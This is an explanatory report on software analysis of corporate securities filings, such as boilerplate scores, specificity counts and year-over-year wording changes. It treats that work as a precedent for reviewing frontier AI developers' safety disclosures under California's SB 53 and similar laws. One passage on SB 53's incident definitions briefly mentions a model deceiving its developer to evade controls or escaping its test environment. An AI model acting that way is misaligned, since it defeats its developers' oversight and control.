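# Textual analysis of corporate filings in securities regulation as a precedent for AI disclosure review

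## What companies file, what AI developers publish, and how software reads text

Textual analysis of corporate filings uses software to measure the wording of reports that companies must submit to a securities regulator. In the United States, that regulator is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress created in 1934 to police the markets in shares and bonds. Its rules rely on disclosure. A company that sells securities to the public must describe its business, finances and risks truthfully, and investors, not the SEC, judge whether it is a good investment. Since the 1990s, economists, accounting researchers and SEC staff have used software to search these filings for padding, quiet changes and signs of fraud. Developers of the most capable AI models now publish safety documents, some under laws that also rely on disclosure, which raises the question of whether the same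 methods would work on them.

### The filings

Form 10-K, the annual report, covers a company's operations, audited accounts and risks in a fixed order of numbered items. Form 10-Q is shorter and updates the accounts after each of the first three quarters. Form 8-K reports single events, such as the departure of a chief executive or a serious cyberattack, in most cases within four business days. Companies file all three in EDGAR, an online database that the SEC phased in between 1993 and 1996 and that anyone can search for free. The fixed layout of the 10-K lets a program find the same section in thousands of reports.

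Researchers looking for warnings in filings have studied Item 1A, the risk factors, most closely. In this section, a company lists the material risks it faces. The SEC has required it in annual reports since December 2005, though the smallest companies may leave it out. A typical entry has a heading that names a risk, followed by a few paragraphs on how it could hurt the business. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, cite an average of 13 pages of risk-related content in recent filings by Fortune 500 companies, the 500 largest in the United States by revenue. They also note that false or incomplete filings can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or criminal charges, and they credit this threat for the generally high quality of the text.

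In securities law, a fact is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy, sell or hold. Suppose a publicly traded bakery chain has forty shops. A broken oven in one shop is not material, but the possible loss of a supermarket contract that brings in half the chain's sales is, even if the chance of losing it is only one in five, because the loss would be large. The US Supreme Court endorsed this weighing of probability against size in 1988. In practice, the company makes the judgement first, using facts that nobody outside has seen, and a regulator or court can review it only later.

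### The documents of AI developers

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies publish two main kinds of safety document. A safety framework is a standing document on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A transparency report, often called a system card or model card, describes a particular model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Incident reports cover events in which a model caused harm or came close to it. Their format is less settled, and by law, most go to governments rather than to the public.

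Frameworks and system cards began as voluntary publications. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader AI safety bill and asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote in response, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It recommended that policymakers both require companies to publish information about their systems and set up ways to verify the claims independently. The legislature drew on the report when it passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

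SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and sorts companies into two tiers. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must write and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to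 over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

The law requires companies to publish their frameworks and, as Fortune (2026) put it, "stick to" them. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need only provide a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. Developers may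 redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

Much of the information that SB 53 requires developers to report is not made public. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If they find an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. These summaries and reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the office must instead produce a yearly report that describes the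 incidents only in anonymous, aggregated form.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control over a model, but only where someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, a developer need not report a model that escapes its test environment and injures nobody, unless the incident fits one of the last two descriptions. Researchers will not get a list of AI incidents from this source to compare with the developers' documents.

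SB 53's drafters also borrowed vocabulary from securities law. The Act bars "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but its definitions do not include "material". In a 10-K, materiality depends on what a reasonable investor would consider important. The Act names no equivalent reader, so it is less clear what a developer may leave out as unimportant.

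The European Union's AI Act applies more broadly, requiring every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

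A companion document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, explains how a company can meet the duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. Signatories to the chapter on safety and security give the AI Office a framework and, before each release, a model report. Their deadlines for a first incident report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to health or property. They publish only summaries of the framework and model reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outside researchers therefore cannot collect the fullest European documents.

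OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer that had signed the Code, or a safety agreement with a US federal agency, as compliant with state rules. SB 53 instead lets a developer substitute another regime only for the incident-reporting duties, and that regime must be a federal one that the Office of Emergency Services has designated as at least roughly as strict.

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. Both laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and a $500 million threshold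 for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law firm Davis Polk says developers will have to file disclosures with the state, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents. They must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The Act also gives a financial regulator broad power to write further rules, a provision that SB 53 largely lacks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names the state's Department of Financial Services as rule-maker and enforcer.

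Federal law could still displace both state regimes. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, and the more direct threat is in Congress. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* covers a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws on AI model development. In July two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced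 AI* (2026). A Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would also override state AI laws.

Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026, and California was still adding to its own rules. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, as LAist reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Most of the federal proposals would keep some form of developer disclosure, so enacting one might affect who receives the documents more than whether developers produce them.

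### How software reads them

The oldest method is to choose words that signal what the researcher wants to measure and have a program count them in every document. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched over 30,000 annual reports from more than 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI anywhere rose from 13% to 51%, and the share that mentioned it among the risk factors rose from 4% to 43%. To test the list, the researchers read a random sample of 385 of the roughly 110,000 matches and found two that were unrelated to AI.

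That check catches false matches but not missed ones. A company that writes about "automated decision tools" and never uses a listed term is not counted, which is why the researchers call their figures slightly conservative. "Liability" is negative in everyday English but a routine heading in a balance sheet, so a general-purpose list of negative words will make ordinary accounts look negative. A count of AI terms also treats a careful account of one product's failures the same as a sentence that any company could have written.

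A more general approach drops the list and counts every word. Each document becomes a row in a large table, with one column for each word that occurs anywhere in the collection. Two short sentences are enough to show the idea:

| | we | may | did | face | cyber | attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We may face cyber attacks" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "We did face cyber attacks" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

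Ordinary statistics apply once text is a row of numbers. The most common similarity score, the cosine, multiplies the two counts in each column, adds up the products and divides the total by the product of the two rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. Here the products add up to 4 and each length is √5, so the score is 4 / (√5 × √5) = 0.8. Scores range from 0 for rows with no words in common to 1 for identical rows. Researchers can also fit a statistical model to the same table to find which words tend to appear in the reports of companies later caught in fraud.

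In the example, one changed word turned a possibility into a fact. An investor would care about that word more than all the others together, yet the two sentences still have similar rows. Word order is also lost, so "the supplier sued the company" and "the company sued the supplier" have identical rows. Researchers often give more weight to words that are rare across the collection, which helps identify what is distinctive about a document but does not restore word order.

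Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, take word order and context into account. A researcher can give the model a passage and ask for a summary, or include written definitions of some labels and ask which one fits. People used to do this work. For the second half of their study, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues hand-labelled 444 sentences on AI risk from 50 companies, using four broad themes (legal, competitive, reputational and societal). Their keyword search had found 50,700 distinct sentences about AI, all of which a language model can label in an afternoon.

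The usual test of whether the labels are right is to have people label a sample without seeing the model's answers and then measure how often the two agree. Each new version of the model needs a new test, because it may draw the line between two labels in a different place. Summaries are harder to check than labels because a reader has to go back to the original to notice what is missing. In studies of past cases, a model trained on news from after a company's collapse may "predict" the fraud by recognising the company's name.

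### Why filings look like a precedent

The SEC turned to software partly because of the volume of filings. It receives about 4,700 a day, according to PLANADVISER's *What Can the SEC Do With AI?*, far more than its staff could read in full. The companies under scrutiny write the filings themselves, and they know more than the reader and have reasons to present things favourably. But the law requires them to file every year, which gives the regulator a long series of comparable texts.

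Much of this holds for frontier developers. SB 53 makes their documents compulsory and somewhat regular, with a yearly review of the framework and a report with each new model, and the companies write about their own products. The documents are also long. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, ran to about 120 pages. But far fewer companies write them. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, described its targets to Ripon Advance as a "handful of companies", while thousands file with the SEC. Researchers studying filings have also been able to check their measures against share prices and proven fraud cases, and the filers faced legal liability for what they wrote. What an AI regulator can take from each method depends on how much the method relied on those conditions.

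## Measuring boilerplate and specificity in risk disclosures

Remington Arms, an American gun maker, warned investors in its 2009 annual report that its business was "subject to economic, market and other factors beyond our control" and that weather and other acts of God could destroy the goods in its warehouses. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013) quotes the passage as an example of vague risk disclosure. It could apply to almost any manufacturer. In 2010 the SEC told companies to avoid generic risk factors "that could apply to any company". Researchers have measured how generic a disclosure is by counting either the wording a company shares with others or the details that only it could have supplied.

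### Counting shared phrases

Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, developed a boilerplate score for the annual reports of more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries outside the United States. Their program splits every sentence into overlapping four-word phrases. For example, "the loss of any customer" contains "the loss of any" and "loss of any customer". The program flags a sentence as possible boilerplate if it contains a phrase found in at least 60% of the reports from the same country. The score is the percentage of a report's words that are in flagged sentences. Like plagiarism checkers, the method relies on the fact that people who write independently seldom choose the same run of words, even on the same subject.

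When the researchers inspected the flagged phrases, they found that the most common ones were mostly ordinary grammar, such as "as a result of", or wording required by law. They therefore added a ceiling, so that a sentence does not count as boilerplate if it contains a phrase that appears in more than 80% of the country's reports or in at least 75% of all the reports in the study. Boilerplate in their sense is wording that is too common to be informative but not universal. The ceiling may also exclude a stock warning that happens to include "as a result of".

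Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, used a simpler rule for American filings, counting a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that at least 75% of all companies used in the same fiscal year. The rule sets no upper limit on how common a phrase can be, so it also counts formulaic legal wording. In the median 10-K, 29% of the words were in boilerplate sentences, compared with 7% for the foreign reports under the narrower rule. Because the two figures cover different countries and use different definitions, they are not evidence that American companies use four times as much boilerplate.

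Both rules require a large number of filers. If three-quarters of several thousand companies across different industries use the same four-word phrase, it is unlikely to describe anything specific to one of them. Among a dozen competitors, three-quarters is only nine companies, which might share a phrase because they share a technology.

### Counting names, dates and amounts

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured the specificity of Item 1A, the risk-factor section, by counting specific items and dividing by the number of words. They counted seven kinds of item: names of people, places and organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates. To find them, they used a named-entity recognition program from Stanford University, which labels names and quantities from their form and context. The reasoning is that "Microsoft" ties a sentence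 to one company's circumstances in a way that "a supplier" does not.

Two invented warnings from the bakery chain in the previous section show how the scores work. The generic version reads: "We depend on key customers. The loss of any of these customers could have a material adverse effect on our business." The concrete version reads: "Northgate Foods bought 48% of our bread in 2025. Its contract ends on 30 June 2026, and losing it could have a material adverse effect on our business." Suppose that "a material adverse effect" passes the 75% threshold and no other phrase does.

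| | Words | Words in boilerplate sentences | Boilerplate | Specific items | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic warning | 21 | 16 | 76% | 0 | 0 per 100 words |
| Concrete warning | 28 | 19 | 68% | 4 | 14 per 100 words |

The specific items are the customer's name, the percentage and the two dates. The warnings differ widely in specificity but have similar boilerplate scores, because a single stock phrase makes the whole sentence count as boilerplate, including the expiry date in it. If the company had ended with "losing it would close our Leeds bakery", its boilerplate score would have dropped to zero and its specificity would have risen to 21 per 100 words. Lang and Stice-Lawrence knew of this weakness and tried alternative versions of their measure, which exempted sentences with informative numbers or flagged a sentence only if stock phrases and filler words made up at least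 60% of it. Their conclusions held.

Specificity scores also don't measure whether a sentence describes a risk or whether it is true. "Our founder, Ann Lee, opened a shop in Leeds on 4 May 1987" would score very well as a risk factor even though it describes no risk, while "Our only oven is unsafe" would score zero. The program would give the same score whether a filing said Northgate bought 48% of the bread or 4.8%, regardless of which figure was true.

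To test whether the program's scores matched readers' impressions, Hope and colleagues asked accounting students to rate the specificity of 95 risk sections of 1,200 to 2,000 words, 19 from each fifth of the program's ranking. The average rating fell steadily from the top fifth to the bottom. Across the 94 sections for which they had answers, the correlation between the students' ratings and the program's scores was 0.51, which leaves about three-quarters of the variation in the ratings unexplained. Each section received roughly one rating, so it is impossible to tell how closely two students would have agreed, and therefore how much of the unexplained variation is due to the program.

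### How the 10-K grew

Dyer and colleagues applied a set of such measures to 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 companies filed for the years 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. The number of words in boilerplate sentences tripled, so boilerplate grew faster than the reports. "Sticky" text, which they define as sentences with at least one eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report, also outgrew the reports. Sentences that a company repeated word for word within one report took up 800 words in 1996 and nearly 3,300 in 2013.

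Readability also declined, at least from 2000. The researchers measured it with the Fog index, which adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words with more than two syllables and multiplies the sum by 0.4. The result is supposed to equal the years of formal education a reader needs. The median 10-K scored 21, roughly the schooling of someone with a doctorate. Reports had become easier to read between 1998 and 2000, probably because the SEC introduced plain-English requirements in 1998.

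The researchers also found that specificity fell by about 0.7 items per 1,000 words each year, against a median of 51, after controlling for company size, debt, losses, complexity and industry. These traits did not explain the trends. Neither did the arrival of newly listed companies, since companies that stayed in the sample throughout showed the same pattern.

To find out what the added text was about, the researchers used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur in the same documents, without being given a list of topics. If "actuarial", "pension" and "retirement" often appear together across thousands of reports, they form a topic, and the program can estimate that a given report is, say, 1.5% about pensions. People still choose the number of topics and name them. The researchers chose 150, partly because adding more did little to improve the model's fit to reports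 it had not been trained on.

They also tested whether the topics made sense to people. Two coders were asked to find the intruder in sets of six words, five of which came from the same topic. In "debt, loan, facility, term, inventory, revolving", the intruder is "inventory". The coders identified the intruder more often with the 150-topic model than with versions that had 200 or 250 topics.

Dyer and colleagues attribute virtually all of the growth in length to three of the 150 topics. In the median report, text on fair value and impairment (what assets are worth now, and when to write them down) grew by about 4,300 words, text on internal controls over accounting by 2,200, and risk-factor text by 2,100. No other topic grew by as much as 600 words. These three increases total 8,600 words, while the median report grew by about 27,000, but medians for individual topics do not add up to the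 median for the whole report. For example, drug companies can add pages on clinical trials without changing the median across all industries. The finding is therefore best read as describing text that companies in general had to add.

The timing suggests that regulation caused these changes in length. Risk-factor text grew slowly while it was voluntary, then rose sharply in 2005, when the SEC made Item 1A compulsory. Internal-control text rose sharply in 2004 and 2005, as new certification rules came in, and reached 3,900 words in 2006. It fell to about 2,100 after a new auditing standard let auditors combine two reports into one, so rule changes could also shorten filings. As a check, the researchers ran their model on 16,038 annual reports from foreign companies that were not subject to the American rules on risk factors and internal controls, and found almost no text on either topic before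 or after those rules took effect.

The added text also differed in kind from the rest of the report. The three topics belong to the category of compliance with SEC and accounting rules, and the table gives their median scores alongside those for all text outside that category.

| Text | Boilerplate | Sticky | Specific items per 1,000 words | Informative numbers per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
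| Risk factors | 29% | 86% | 14 | 1 |
| Internal controls | 87% | 90% | 26 | 4 |
| Fair value and impairment | 36% | 84% | 19 | 6 |
| Text outside the compliance category | 23% | 65% | 54 | 19 |

For a regulator, which companies add boilerplate matters more than the average increase. Dyer and colleagues compared the fifth of companies with the most volatile shares to the fifth with the least. The volatile companies already had substantial risk text before 2005 and added relatively little when the rule took effect. The stable companies had less to warn about but added a great deal, and their additions had more boilerplate and repetition and fewer numbers. On internal controls, companies at high and low risk of control problems lengthened their text almost equally, but the low-risk companies again used more boilerplate and repetition and fewer numbers. On fair value, by contrast, companies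 with many intangible assets, for which the rule was most relevant, expanded their text by more than twice as much as those with few. Requiring all companies to describe their risks thus produced the least informative text from those with the least to report. A later section covers the legal reasons companies have for writing this way.

### Whether investors react

Dyer and colleagues did not test whether generic text is useless to its intended readers. Other researchers have tried to, using share prices to measure usefulness.

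Campbell and colleagues asked whether risk factors reflect the risks a company faces. They started with almost 45,000 10-Ks filed between 2005 and 2009, extracted the risk sections their software could read, and counted keywords for five kinds of risk: financial, tax, legal, other risks common to the whole economy, and other risks specific to the company. Companies that looked riskier beforehand wrote more, and they gave more of the section to the kinds of risk they faced. Those with heavy debts wrote proportionally more about financial risk, and those with low tax bills wrote proportionally more about tax risk.

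Investors also appeared to learn from the risk disclosures. The researchers built a model of how much risk text to expect from each company, which explained about 80% of the differences between companies. When a company wrote more than expected, its share price tended to fall around the filing date. Afterwards the price swung more and moved more closely with the market. Once the researchers had allowed for this higher risk, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for the share was narrower, a sign that some investors no longer knew so much more than others.

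Kravet and Muslu (2013), whose research Hope and colleagues describe as among the closest to their own, studied changes in the whole 10-K. They counted sentences containing words for risk or uncertainty and found that when a company added such sentences, trading volume rose around the filing and the share price became more volatile. Analysts' revisions to their earnings forecasts also differed more from one another. One of their examples is Take-Two, the publisher of the Grand Theft Auto games, which warned in its 10-K that it might lose key staff at its Rockstar studio. The standard deviation of its daily returns rose from 2.6% in the 60 days before the filing to 3.1% in the 60 days after. This is weak evidence because it is a single case and other news in those two months could also have affected the share price.

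The results were weaker for changes that set a company apart from others in its industry that year. This partly supports critics of boilerplate, since what a company added independently seemed to matter less than what the whole industry was adding. It also suggests that shared wording can be informative. If every airline starts to write about fuel prices, investors learn something about the industry, but not which airline is in trouble.

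Hope and colleagues tested whether more specific risk disclosures were associated with stronger market reactions, using 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011. They measured the size of the abnormal return over the three days around each filing, ignoring its direction because a precise warning can bring bad news or relief. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity was associated with an extra movement of 0.08 percentage points, compared with an average movement of 4%. Trading volume was about 2% higher, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Effects of this size can be detected across thousands of filings but are too small to see in a single one.

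The researchers split the seven kinds of particulars into quantities (money, percentages, dates and times) and names. Quantities were clearly linked to the market's reaction, with sums of money and dates mattering most, but names had no statistically significant link. Investors sometimes care about names. In 2015, a group of them sued the furniture retailer Wayfair for failing to name its competitor Overstock among its risks. But a score that gives "Overstock" and "$40 million" equal weight counts names as much as quantities, even though the evidence that names matter is weaker.

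Companies that spend more on research tend to write less specific risk factors, presumably because detail would help their rivals. In separate tests, the link between specificity and market reaction appeared only among companies that reported no research spending, although for returns the difference between companies with and without such spending was not statistically significant. The evidence is therefore weakest for companies that report research spending, the group that AI developers most resemble.

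The same study examined 627 cases from Morgan Stanley, which since 2007 had required its analysts to give an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each share alongside their main forecast. A good analyst should set these two values far apart when the share is likely to end up far from the forecast. The width of the range tracked how far shares later ended up from the forecast for companies in the top fifth for specificity, but not for those in the bottom fifth. This test comes closer to measuring understanding than price movements do, but the sample is small and comes from a single employer.

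None of these studies can establish that the wording caused the reaction, because companies do not choose their words at random. A company that has just lost a large customer has a name and a date to report, but its shares would move even if it told investors some other way. Hope and colleagues partly addressed this problem by controlling for more than twenty features of the company and its filing, including the market's reaction to its earnings announcement. They also tested whether each company's 2006 score was associated with reactions in 2001 to 2004, before Item 1A existed. It was not, so the score is unlikely to reflect a permanent trait that makes a company's shares volatile. That test cannot rule out the effect of fresh news that reached the market and the risk section at the same time.

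Price reactions also don't show whether a warning was true or complete. Investors cannot react to a serious risk that a company leaves out, so the filing may look unremarkable. A lack of price reaction doesn't prove that a section is worthless either, since its readers may already have known the contents.

An experiment can test whether wording causes investors to react differently, because the researcher decides who reads which version. Arikan (2021), in *The effect of boilerplate language on nonprofessional investors' judgments*, gave non-professional investors either a generic or a more specific version of a risk disclosure. Those who read the generic version reacted less strongly at first, provided they already had information about the risk fresh in memory. When the risk came true, they were more surprised, found the company less credible and revised their judgements more. These results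 may not carry over fully to real markets, because professional investors do much of the trading there and have other sources of information.

### Common wording that still carries information

Critics say that risk factors are mostly boilerplate, while market studies find that they inform investors. Much of the apparent conflict comes from using "boilerplate" to mean several different faults. By the phrase-counting rule, 29% of risk-factor text is boilerplate, not much more than the 23% for text outside the compliance category. Risk-factor text differs far more from that other text in how often companies repeat it from year to year and in how few specifics it contains. The rule can miss these faults because it only detects four-word phrases that most companies use.

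Measured specificity depends on which text is counted as risk disclosure. Hope and colleagues found about 54 specific items per 1,000 words in Item 1A, four times what Dyer and colleagues found for the risk-factor topic. Part of the gap arises because Hope and colleagues left filler words out of the total. The rest probably comes from which text was scored. Hope and colleagues scored the whole section, while Dyer and colleagues scored the paragraphs that their model assigned to the risk topic, wherever they appeared in the annual report. The leading words of that topic are "results", "future", "ability", "result" and "adversely", so a paragraph in Item 1A about a particular patent or drug trial would tend to fall under another topic. That leaves the most generic paragraphs to represent risk factors as a whole. By both measures, companies were more specific elsewhere in the report.

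A company's choice of subjects also conveys information, even when the wording is boilerplate. Campbell and colleagues measured how much companies wrote and on what subjects, so a page of stock phrases about tax disputes still counted as a page about tax. If companies with low tax bills are the ones that include such a page, its presence is informative. Their expectation model could predict most of the variation in risk text, and the unpredictable remainder was the part associated with changes in share prices. The researchers did not treat their results as an answer to the critics. They wrote that the disclosures were informative even in a possibly "flawed" state, and that more company-specific text might help investors further.

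Averages over a whole section may hide differences between risks. *Simultaneously Discovering and Quantifying Risk Types from Textual Risk Disclosures* used a topic model to separate the risks in 10-Ks and found that disclosing some types raised investors' perception of risk, disclosing others lowered it, and the rest made no difference. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* also compared individual risk factors instead of counting words. It found that greater changes in them were associated with a lower variance risk premium, which uses option prices to measure what investors pay for protection against uncertain swings. This need not contradict the finding that extra risk text goes with more volatile shares, because the same disclosure can persuade investors that a company is riskier than they thought and make them more certain of how risky it is.

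The Covid-19 pandemic made copying easier to study, because in early 2020 no company had an old Covid-19 risk factor to reuse. Choi, Gulati, Liu and Pritchard studied how about 3,000 firms copied one another's wording on the new risk. Some overlap was bound to occur even without copying, because companies in the same business, such as cinemas or hotels, lost customers to lockdowns at about the same time. Counting shared phrases doesn't show whether a company copied another's warning or faced the same problem. To find out, researchers need outside information on how badly the pandemic hit each firm, such as the sales figures of listed companies.

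### From counting phrases to asking a model

Large language models can help with some of these difficulties. *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023) used ChatGPT to summarise the section of the annual report in which managers discuss their results, and transcripts of their calls with investors. The summaries were far shorter than the originals and amplified their tone, whether upbeat or gloomy. The paper defined "bloat" as the proportion of a document's text that disappeared in the summary. Companies with more bloated documents had share prices that absorbed news less efficiently, and there were wider gaps between what their different investors knew.

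Bloat captures padding that phrase counts miss. A company can pad its report with sentences that are entirely its own, and the four-word rule will not flag them. But the score depends on which content the model keeps and on the instructions it received. The tone of the summaries explained share-price reactions better than the tone of the full documents did, which is good evidence that the model kept what traders cared about. This comparison would not reveal whether the model had dropped a warning about a rare and severe risk that traders had ignored.

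Human judgement is the natural benchmark for labels such as whether a warning is generic or describes an event that has already happened. Older methods set a modest standard. The students' ratings matched the specificity score only loosely, and the intruder test for topics showed that people could recognise a subject but did not show that the program had put each paragraph under the right one. The 444 sentences hand-labelled by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are closer to what is needed for testing a language model, because the labels apply to single sentences and a model can be scored on each. Such a test should include sentences that two people have labelled separately. If they agree on only 80% of them, a model that agrees with one of them on 80% is doing about as well as a second person, and a researcher who wants better results has to write clearer definitions before looking for a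 better model.

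## Year-over-year changes in wording and what followed

Dyer and colleagues found that much of a risk section repeats the previous year's wording. Someone at the company chose to add or rewrite the rest, perhaps because something had happened. Researchers have used software to measure how much each company changed its reports, then checked its later share price, earnings and, in some cases, solvency.

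### Two formulas and one missing word

The Jaccard score compares the sets of distinct words in two texts, A and B. It divides the number of words found in both by the number found in either:

Jaccard = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The cosine, introduced earlier, also takes account of how often each word occurs. If **a** and **b** are the two rows of word counts, and ‖**a**‖ and ‖**b**‖ their lengths, then

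cosine = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ × ‖**b**‖)

Suppose a toy maker writes "We may face claims over product safety" one year and "We face claims over product safety" the next. The sentences share six of seven distinct words, so their Jaccard score is 6/7 = 0.86. Each word occurs once per sentence, so their cosine similarity is 6/(√7 × √6) = 0.93. The sentences are nearly identical by either score, but a possible event has become an actual one, a difference that can decide a lawsuit, as a later section explains. In a 10-K of 45,000 words, deleting one "may" would barely change either score. Scores for whole documents can therefore detect bad news only if companies that have it tend to rewrite much more than one word.

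The two scores also handle repetition differently. If a company uses the word "recall" eighty times instead of thirty, its Jaccard score stays the same because the word was already in the set, but its cosine score falls slightly. Cosine scores are usually high because words such as "the" and "of" make up much of any long English text and their frequency hardly varies from year to year.

### From weaker price reactions to "Lazy Prices"

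*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) started from a puzzle in earlier work. Brown and Tucker (2011) had used cosine similarity to compare each company's management's discussion, where managers explain the year's results, with the previous year's version. Larger changes in the text were associated with later changes in the company's performance and finances, and with stronger share-price responses around the filing date. Over the years, however, the price response weakened, while the section grew longer and more like the previous year's. Brown and Tucker suggested that the section was becoming less useful to investors.

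The response may also be weaker because investors have stopped noticing the changes, in which case share prices would reflect the information later, when events revealed it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to track share prices for months after the filing.

Cohen and colleagues measured changes in wording in the 10-Ks and 10-Qs in EDGAR from 1995 to 2014, about 87,000 annual and 258,000 quarterly reports. They removed tables, exhibits and images, then compared each report with the one for the same period a year earlier, because many businesses are seasonal. They scored each pair in four ways: cosine similarity, Jaccard similarity, the fewest edits needed to turn the old text into the new one, and a side-by-side comparison like Track Changes in Microsoft Word. For the side-by-side score, they divided the number of words in altered passages by the size of the documents.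 The average cosine score was 0.87 and the average Jaccard score was 0.39. The measures agreed only loosely, with a correlation of about 0.2 between the cosine and side-by-side scores.

Each month the researchers sorted companies into fifths by similarity and calculated the return on a hypothetical portfolio that bought shares in the fifth with the fewest changes and sold short the fifth with the most. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. The portfolio held each company's shares for three months, starting the month after the company filed, so an investor could have used this strategy at the time.

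When the researchers weighted each share by the company's market value, the portfolio earned 0.34% to 0.58% a month, depending on the similarity measure and the adjustment for risk. The upper figure comes to about 7% a year. Most of this was abnormal return, the part that standard risk models do not explain. On average, share prices did not react detectably when the companies filed. The gap between the two groups opened over the next six months and did not close.

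The paper's main example is Baxter International, a maker of medical products. Its 10-K of 23 February 2010 mentioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 48 times, up from 28 the year before, and its Colleague infusion pump 79 times, up from 28. Baxter had said in the previous report that additional charges for the pump were possible. It now said that "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments" were possible. The share price did not react. In late April the *New York Times* reported that the FDA was tightening its oversight of infusion pumps, and in early May that Baxter was recalling the Colleague, at an expected cost of $400 million to $600 million. The shares lost more than 20% in the two weeks around the articles. Other news may have contributed to the fall, and the researchers picked this case knowing how it ended, so it illustrates a telling change in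 wording but is not evidence of how common such changes are.

### Which changes mattered, and what came after them

Companies rewrote management's discussion more than any other section, where managers have the most freedom and new results to explain each time. But changes in that section predicted returns less strongly than changes in the risk factors. Changes in the sections on legal proceedings and market risk also predicted lower returns by some measures. Cohen and colleagues call the results suggestive because they varied from one measure to another.

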